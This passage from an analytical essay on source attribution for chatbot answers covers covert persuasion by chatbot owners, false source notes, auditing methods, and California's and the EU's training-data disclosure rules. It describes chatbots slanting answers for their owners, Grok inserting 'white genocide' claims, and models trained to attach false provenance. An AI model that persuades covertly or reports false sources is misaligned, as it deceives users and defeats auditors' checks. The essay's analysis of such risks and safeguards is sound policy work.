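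Eight weeks with the chatbot moved opinion on basic income by 0.034 standard deviations, about a tenth of the 0.36 produced by a single openly persuasive conversation. The effect was small partly because the chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people it was meant to persuade never encountered the subject. But even for people who received the arguments, Velez and colleagues estimated an effect of only 0.068, perhaps because a passing remark is much weaker than a sustained argument.

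These results are reassuring about an owner who inserts political remarks into conversations about other things. They are less reassuring about the supplement company, because its customers raise the subject themselves when they ask about leg cramps. An owner who changes which sources an answer relies on doesn't have to bring up a new topic. Velez and colleagues changed only the chatbot's instructions, and they acknowledge that a chatbot drawing on biased sources could have a larger effect.

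### What ordinary models already do

Ordinary models could imitate a community's writing long before anyone proposed tagging sources. McGuffie and Newhouse (2020), in *The Radicalization Risks of GPT-3 and Advanced Neural Language Models*, asked GPT-3 about QAnon, an American conspiracy theory that began with anonymous posts online. When they asked whether the poster was really a military intelligence official, GPT-3's answer was that there was no evidence for it. After they put three slanted questions and answers at the start of the prompt, its answer to the same question was "Yes". With suitable examples, GPT-3 could also continue threads from a neo-Nazi forum in the style of its members.

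GPT-3 learned how these communities write from ordinary training, without source tags. Its predecessor, GPT-2, had needed 10 to 12 hours of extra training to imitate extremist manifestos. McGuffie and Newhouse judged the output themselves and did not test it on readers, so their study is evidence that GPT-3 can imitate these communities, but not that its output persuades people. The study does show that a model can write false content in the style of a trusted source without source awareness.

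Documented influence operations, such as the Pravda network, also operate without source awareness. Pushing a political claim through a chatbot doesn't require it either. In May 2025, as Velez and colleagues recount, the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments.

Source awareness might make the bias more precise. An owner could favour one publisher on one subject and leave everything else alone, so that the chatbot still did well on general tests of accuracy. The supplement company's chatbot could be right about antibiotics, vaccines and sleep, and biased only about magnesium. An owner can already do part of this by implanting a single false fact, as Slocum and colleagues did. Source labels might make it easier to shift many related answers together, but nobody seems to have compared a source-aware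 model with an ordinary one at this task. The fourth premise is therefore plausible for selective truth but poorly supported for imitation.

### False reports of where an answer came from

The case for the fourth premise is strongest for false source notes. A chatbot without a provenance system can already invent a citation, but a reader can look it up. A note saying that an answer rests mostly on clinical trials describes the model's training, which the reader can't inspect. Mo and colleagues warned that someone could train a model to give false tags. Training it to write "clinical trials" after answers learned from product pages may be no harder than training it to label them correctly.

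False source notes could also arise without a plan to deceive. *Risks from AI persuasion*, an essay from GPT-3's time, imagines regulators requiring AI systems to explain themselves without properly defining a correct explanation, so companies train their systems to give reasons that sound plausible. A law that required source notes but didn't require anyone to check them could have the same result. If a company trained its chatbot on customers' ratings, and customers preferred answers that appeared to rest on medical journals, the chatbot would learn to mention journals whether or not its answers relied on them.

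It is uncertain how much such a note would mislead people. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) tested several indicators attached to chatbot answers. Before people learned whether the answer was right, source labels and confidence labels got the best ratings for accuracy and trust, but the differences were small. Once people knew, the indicators made little difference. Someone with leg cramps may never find out whether the answer was right, so a false note could keep reassuring them.

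An explicit verdict may influence people more than a list of sources does. Hoq, Facciani and Weninger (2025), in *AI Credibility Signals Outrank Institutions and Engagement in Shaping News Perception*, showed political headlines to 1,000 people, some with a credibility score from an AI system. The scores affected people's judgements more than likes and shares did, and reduced partisan bias. A dishonest owner of such a system could exploit this influence by giving high scores to the sources they want people to believe.

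False notes would be riskier to publish if someone outside the company could trace the chatbot's answers, because influence estimates and searches of the training text don't rely on the chatbot's own report. If the note names clinical trials, but an auditor finds that removing the product pages changes the answer and removing the trials doesn't, the auditor has good evidence that the note is false.

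Checking a note about an answer's sources requires access to the training data and usually the weights, which the model's owner controls. Outsiders can test which texts a model can complete, but DFRLab says this does not let them reconstruct its training data precisely. A dishonest owner could hand over a cleaned-up collection of documents or a different version of the model, or pick whichever attribution method supports the note. If journals and product pages make the same claim, estimates of their influence may be too imprecise to show which affected the answer more.

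Outside attribution also does little to catch answers that are true but selective. If the chatbot mentions only the trials in which magnesium helped, an auditor will trace each statement to a real trial in a respectable journal. Finding the trials that the answer leaves out takes someone who knows the medical literature.

### Whether readers gain as much as deceivers

A reader who learns that an answer is misleading can recover from it. In Costello and colleagues' first experiment, participants had a second conversation in which they learned that the AI had misled them and saw each false claim corrected. Their belief in the conspiracy theory fell by 19 points, ending about 6 points below where it had started. But the correction came immediately, from researchers who knew which conversations had been deceptive. In ordinary life, someone first has to discover the deception, and source information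 could help them do that.

The wording of a warning matters too. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), a chatbot raised support for a policy by 12.6 points without a label and by 13.1 points when a label identified it as AI, even though nearly everyone remembered the label. Disclosing that the chatbot was meant to persuade people did reduce its effect. By analogy, though this has not been tested, a note that an answer relies on magnesium sellers' pages might help readers more than a general warning about AI, because it identifies a motive.

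Whether source labels help readers or deceivers more depends heavily on who has access to them. A company that keeps the labels private can use them to slant its answers, while readers and auditors get no benefit from them. Publishing the labels and the evidence behind them would let auditors check the company's answers. It would help deceivers little, because they can already buy ratings of publishers.

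The fifth premise is therefore the weakest reason not to build provenance-aware models. If honest developers gave up on them, deceivers could still label text themselves, as Paschalides and colleagues did, or implant a falsehood without labels. Readers, who can't inspect a model's training, would lose more than deceivers. But the premise holds where a dishonest owner writes the source notes and nobody checks them, because the notes give readers false confidence.

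### Safeguards and their costs

No single safeguard covers all the harms.

| Safeguard | False content in a trusted manner | Selective truth | False source notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training the model to be accurate | Reduces it | Leaves much of it | Helps only if it covers the notes |
| Restricting access to source controls | Stops some users and staff | Stops some users and staff | Stops some users and staff |
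| Auditing answers from outside | Can detect it | Can detect it by comparing answers | Cannot detect them alone |
| Attributing answers from outside | May show the real sources | Does little | Can expose them |

Training a model for accuracy has little downside when the developer is honest. When Costello and colleagues instructed a model to use only accurate arguments, the instruction greatly weakened its case for conspiracy theories without significantly weakening its case against them. The main drawback of such training is that the model's owner can undo it.

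Restricting access means only a few people can change how much weight a model gives to a publisher or a political side. This prevents customers and most of the company's staff from tampering with a chatbot. But it leaves the controls with the owner, whose misuse of them is the concern here, and it may shut out researchers who want to study them. A company could require two departments to approve every change and keep a log for outside inspectors, though this would slow corrections when a source turns out to be wrong.

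Auditors can test a chatbot's answers without seeing its training data. Velez and colleagues point out that covert persuasion has to appear in what a chatbot tells people, so auditors could ask it the same questions regularly and look for changes. If a chatbot raises a subject such as basic income in 3.4% of conversations, as theirs did, an auditor needs 87 ordinary conversations for a 95% chance of seeing it, because 0.966⁸⁷ is just under 0.05. If the owner targets only one user in a hundred, the number rises to about 8,800. A single mention doesn't show that the chatbot was modified, so the auditor also needs to compare it with an unmodified one.

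The conversations that matter most are also private. Lawfare notes that others can flag a false post on social media, but outsiders have nothing to examine when a chatbot makes a false claim. Auditors could ask people to donate their conversations, but the donors would lose some privacy and might not resemble the people the owner is targeting.

The risk of losing customers is a weaker check on a chatbot's owner. Participants whom Velez and colleagues' chatbot tried to persuade rated it as slightly more biased than other participants did, and were slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. A government that runs a chatbot for political purposes might accept losing some users.

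Large buyers can demand more of vendors than individual customers can. CyberScoop reports that the White House requires federal agencies to buy only ideologically neutral language models, and argues that vendors should also supply data on which sources their models cite. Such data would help expose a slant in the sources a model retrieves, but would not cover what the model learned in training. A neutrality rule also lets a government decide what counts as neutral, including on questions about its own record.

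*Risks from AI persuasion* suggests that independent groups could certify models as truthful. The essay warns that this has to happen early, because the owners of highly persuasive systems could later use those systems to take over any certification effort.

All these measures work best on a company with a known product and something to lose. Hackenburg and colleagues optimised an openly available model with 8 billion parameters for persuasion, and it became at least as persuasive as a 2024 version of GPT-4o. Many such models can run on a laptop. Someone who uses one to write posts under false names doesn't have to ask anyone for access to its controls, and auditors have no public chatbot to test.

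## What can be shown to users and outside auditors

Fully tracing an answer requires the model's training text and its weights, and few people outside the developer have both. Hohensinner and colleagues conclude that researchers can find out where a model stores what it learned from a source only if the developer fully discloses the weights and the sources. People with less access can still establish some of the four relations.

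### What each party can establish

| Access | Influence | Support | Textual match | Plausible source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer, with data and weights | Can estimate it and test it by retraining | Can check training text and public pages | Can search all the training text | Can calculate it from the true mix of sources |
| Auditor with data only | Can test it on a substitute model | Can check training text and public pages | Can search all the training text | Can calculate it from the true mix of sources |
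| Auditor with weights only | Can score a page, but not tell whether it was in the training data | Can check public pages | Can test whether the model recites a known text | Can calculate it from a guessed mix |
| User with answers only | Cannot measure it | Can check public pages | Can search the web for the same words | Can guess from the wording and the claim |

An auditor who has only the training data could train small models with and without the magnesium sellers' pages, though the results might not apply to the chatbot.

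An auditor with only the weights can calculate how one more step of training on a seller's page would change the answer about cramps. The calculation works equally well for a page published after the model was trained, so a large predicted change doesn't show that the model trained on the page. Recitation is better evidence, because a model that continues a long and unusual passage word for word almost certainly trained on some copy of it.

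An auditor can also use recitation to check training data that a developer hands over. Suppose the auditor finds 200 distinctive passages that the model can recite, then searches the data for them. If 30 are missing, the data is incomplete or belongs to a different model. Finding all 200 would be weaker evidence that the data is complete, because a model can recite only a small part of what it trained on, and a dishonest developer might have removed other text.

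Users can compare many answers and notice a slant, as Waight and colleagues did by asking the same questions in two languages. If an answer includes links, users can also open the linked pages and check whether they support its claims. *Attribution in the Age of AI* (2026), published by the non-profit Creative Commons, cites a study in which over 30% of the answers from leading search-enabled models gave no attribution.

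A developer could also keep the data and run searches for an auditor, returning only the number of matching pages from each publisher. The auditor could test whether the developer was searching the real data by including passages the model had recited.

### California's AB 2013

Two laws now require developers to tell the public something about their training data. California's *Civil Code section 3111*, enacted through the bill AB 2013, has applied since 1 January 2026. It requires developers to post documentation on their websites for any generative AI system, free or paid, that was released since 2022 and that Californians can use. It exempts systems used only for security or for flying aircraft, and defence systems available only to a federal entity.

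The section lists twelve topics, none of which is about individual answers. Developers have to give the sources or owners of their datasets, the number of data points (a range is enough) and the period of collection. They must also disclose whether they bought or licensed the data, whether it includes copyrighted material or personal information, and whether they used synthetic data.

The law requires a "high-level summary" but doesn't define how detailed it must be. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers all the company's systems together in five short paragraphs. It gives the size of the datasets as trillions of tokens and states that some of the data may be copyrighted or personal, but doesn't name any datasets.

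xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, sued to block the law in December 2025. Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes its description of the law as a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". The company argues that California is taking its property without compensation, which the Fifth Amendment forbids, and forcing it to speak, in breach of the First. It also argues that the law is too vague.

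Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, explains that xAI's property claim depends on how much detail the state demands. If the Attorney General accepts summaries as general as OpenAI's, xAI will find it hard to show that compliance means giving up a secret. It helps xAI that the law also covers models released before it existed, when a company could reasonably have expected confidentiality.

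The free-speech claim depends on how strictly the court should examine the law. xAI wants strict scrutiny, under which California would have to show that the law serves a compelling interest and is closely fitted to it. California regards the summaries as commercial speech, like other factual information about a product, and commercial speech gets a more lenient test. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026), filed in support of the state, compares the summary to an ingredient label and points out that developers don't have to hand over datasets, algorithms or source code.

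In March 2026 a federal judge refused to block the law while the case continued. According to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026), he found that xAI relied on generalisations and hypothetical cases. xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, which heard arguments on 18 November. One judge asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. According to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026), the court had not published a decision by 28 November. The appeal concerns only whether to suspend the law temporarily, so the constitutional questions will remain open whichever side wins. Developers must comply with the law in the meantime.

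California's best defence is that the law requires very little. That may well be enough to win in court, but it also means the summaries could be almost useless to someone tracing an answer.

### The European template

The European Union's AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of the content used to train any general-purpose model, including open-source models. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out what the summary must contain. The requirement took effect on 2 August 2025 for new models, and developers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for older ones. Enforcement began on 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

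The template is more specific than California's law. Developers must name each public dataset that makes up more than 3% of the public datasets they used for a given type of content. For text they scraped themselves, they must list the top 10% of website domains, ranked by how much content they took from each. A small company can list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.

Other parts require much less. For data licensed from rights holders, a developer reports only that it has such agreements and whether they cover text, images, audio or video. It names other private datasets only if they are publicly known. It reports the total amount of text as one of three ranges, the middle one running from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. The European Commission doesn't require the exact mix of sources, to protect trade secrets. Developers also don't have to report pages that a chatbot retrieves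 while answering, unless the model learns from them.

Compliance started slowly. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) sets out 242 measures for grading the summaries, but an exhaustive search had found only five summaries to grade by 12 January 2026. None came from the major developers, although many of those developers had released updated models.

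OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) followed in September. It reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text and names one public dataset, Common Crawl. The template calls for a list of domain names, or directions to one, but the summary instead gives categories such as patent repositories, government resources and "community and general-interest sites". It also says that earlier OpenAI models, including GPT-5.6, generated some of the training data, so a full account of the sources would have to include those models' training data. The Commission's AI Office can order corrections if it finds a summary inadequate.

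### Why a dataset summary cannot trace an answer

A summary of training data is the same for every answer the model gives, so it can't show how the sources behind one answer differ from those behind another. For example, GPT-6 Astra's summary would be the same for a question about leg cramps as for one about the moons of Jupiter.

The disclosed units are also too large. Common Crawl contains web pages of every kind, so a reader can't tell from its name whether researchers or shops had more influence on an answer about magnesium. If a developer used 10 trillion tokens of public datasets, a collection of up to 300 billion tokens could go unnamed because it fell below the European threshold. A specialised medical dataset might be a tiny fraction of that size and still affect most of the model's health answers. Similarly, a shop with 20 pages about magnesium would probably not be among the top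 10% of domains.

If a developer published the exact share of its training text that came from shops, forums and journals, users and auditors could use those shares as priors when calculating a plausible source for an answer. They still wouldn't know how likely each kind of source was to produce that answer, or whether removing it from the training text would have changed anything.

The summaries can help an auditor decide which publisher to test first, for example if the domain list includes a state broadcaster or a large supplement shop. The European Commission recommends that developers tell rights holders, on request, whether they used content from a domain that isn't listed, but this is voluntary. The AI Office won't check whether particular works were in the data.

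### Reasons for withholding the data

Simpson, in *xAI v. Bonta*, reports xAI's argument that datasets are trade secrets because companies curate them to gain an advantage and work hard to keep them private. This is a good reason not to publish a full list of datasets with their proportions and filters, which a rival could copy, but a much weaker reason not to tell a reader that an answer about cramps probably came from sellers' pages. A rival could ask millions of questions and piece this information together from the notes on sources, but a developer could make that harder by telling users only the kinds of publisher and naming individual publishers only to auditors bound by confidentiality.

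Copyright gives developers another motive for not disclosing training sources. *OpenAI Urges Lawmakers to Drop Copyright Focus* (Wu, 2025) reports that an OpenAI representative told California lawmakers not to make developers disclose to copyright holders whether their works are in the training data. The representative pointed instead to the company's agreements with news organisations. Developers are understandably reluctant, because a note naming a newspaper could become evidence in that newspaper's lawsuit. But the public has little reason to protect a company from claims that might be justified, and one of the European summary's stated purposes is to help rights holders enforce their rights.

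Privacy is the best reason for keeping some of the training text closed to the public. OpenAI reports training on people's interactions with products such as ChatGPT, subject to those users' settings. If all the training data were publicly searchable, anyone who typed the right phrase could find a stranger's conversation about an illness. A provenance note could list "user conversations" as a category without quoting them.

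Privacy is also a reason for disclosure, because people may want to know whether a company trained a model on their personal data. Researchers at two Californian universities asked OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and others for this information. None of the replies addressed the request, according to NYU Engelberg Center's *Tech Policy Experts at NYU, UCLA, and USC Call On CPPA*.

On the other side, Jack Hardinges and Irina Bejan argue in *Attribution in the Age of AI* that attribution lets readers verify a claim, respects the people whose work made it possible, and brings them visitors and income. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), about its own brief in the Ninth Circuit case, adds the political argument that a few large companies control the information about systems that increasingly shape public life, and that people need some of this information to make decisions as consumers and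 citizens.

Hardinges and Bejan argue that missing attribution is avoidable. Their main evidence comes from retrieval. Claude divides the pages it fetches into numbered chunks and cites the chunks that support its claims, and an optional feature copies quotations directly from the source. Models from the company Pleias write the answer and the supporting quotations together, which is more flexible but can't guarantee that the quotations are exact. These methods justify optimism about attributing answers based on retrieved pages, but not answers that come from a model's weights.

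The case for crediting sources is therefore strongest where crediting them is already easy. For knowledge stored in the model's parameters, the reasons for secrecy seem to justify withholding the raw training text from the public, but not preventing independent auditors from searching it.

### A provenance note for the magnesium answer

A note under the chatbot's reply about leg cramps, which it wrote without searching the web, could look like this, with all the figures invented:

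| Heading | Text shown to the reader |
|---|---|
| In short | We found no clinical trial that backs this answer. It probably reflects pages from companies that sell magnesium. |
| Supports | "Stops leg cramps": 46 pages run by 12 sellers state this. The largest review of trials we found reported little benefit. "Within two weeks": we found no study that tested this. |
| Matches | "Most people notice a difference within two weeks" appears on 212 pages in the training text. Only 9 mention magnesium. A match does not show that the claim is true or that the model learned it there. |
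| Probably influenced | Sellers' pages, as a group. Five small models trained with these pages recommended magnesium in 74 to 85 of every 100 answers. Five trained without them did so in 25 to 45. We are not sure the full model would change as much, and we cannot name a single page as the cause. |
| Reliability | Sellers on whether magnesium works: low (18 of 60 checked claims were true). Sellers on doses: high (57 of 60). |
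| Political alignment | We found no consistent political slant. These companies do have a financial interest in the claim. |

The summary comes first because someone deciding whether to buy tablets mainly needs to know that the trials don't support the claim. The support line counts owners as well as pages, so that one company with many websites isn't mistaken for many independent sources. A tool such as OLMoTrace could find the matches if the developer gave it the training text.

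The influence line takes the most computation to produce. Developers couldn't retrain ten models for every reply, so they would have to run such tests in advance on common subjects and reuse the results. For other subjects, the line should read "not tested". If it were left out, readers might assume that the supporting pages also caused the answer. The chatbot shouldn't write this line, since a model can learn to attach a convincing source name to an answer that came from somewhere else.

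Checking sixty claims gives only a rough reliability rating. With a result of 18 out of 60, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 20% to 43%, but "low" would be a fair description throughout that range. The separate rating for doses matters because readers might otherwise dismiss the sellers' correct safety information along with their exaggerated promises.

A source's political alignment hardly matters for a question about magnesium. For a question about a vaccine shortage, users might read in the note that a state broadcaster's delivery figures are rated reliable and that its coverage consistently favours the government.

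An auditor would need a longer version, with the list of pages in each group, the attribution method, the date the developer chose it, and the results of each training run.

### How people respond to displayed sources

*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) found that people trusted a chatbot's answers more when they had citations, even random ones. Participants saw answers with zero, one or five citations, some relevant and others random. Those who checked the citations trusted the answers less, although people who already had doubts may have been more likely to check.

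*Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in about 12,000 votes from people comparing pairs of answers by search-enabled models. The number of citations affected which answer people preferred, even when the cited pages did not directly support the claims.

Given these findings, a hurried reader of the sample note might see "46 pages" and "212 pages" and feel reassured, although neither number is evidence that magnesium works. This is another reason to begin the note with a plain statement that no trial backs the answer, and perhaps to hide the counts until the reader asks for them.

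There is some disagreement about whether to give readers a conclusion. The Federation of American Scientists' *Strengthening Information Integrity with Provenance for AI-Generated Text Using ‘Fuzzy Provenance’ Solutions* proposes a display that lets readers highlight a passage of online text and see, within one click, other websites that contain the same words. In one example, a claim that ginger works far better than chemotherapy appears on fact-checking sites and in unreliable social media posts. The memo cites research suggesting that people respond better to context they can interpret themselves than to a label, which can backfire. But Hoq and colleagues found that explicit credibility scores affected how people judged headlines. The sample note gives both a conclusion and the evidence for it, but nobody has tested whether this combination works better than either alone.

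The wording of uncertainty also affects how readily people accept an answer. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions, some of them with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the engine expressed doubt in the first person, as in the title, people agreed with it less and got more answers right, though they still accepted some of its wrong answers. An impersonal phrase such as "It's not clear, but..." had a weaker effect that could have been due to chance. The influence line in the sample note therefore reads "We are not sure" instead of "The effect is uncertain", although the experiment tested doubts about answers, not about their sources.

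Researchers could test the note by showing people correct and incorrect health answers, each with its own note, another answer's note, or no note. A useful note would lower belief in the incorrect answers but not in the correct ones. If another answer's note raised trust as much as the answer's own, people would be responding to the presence of a note rather than its contents.
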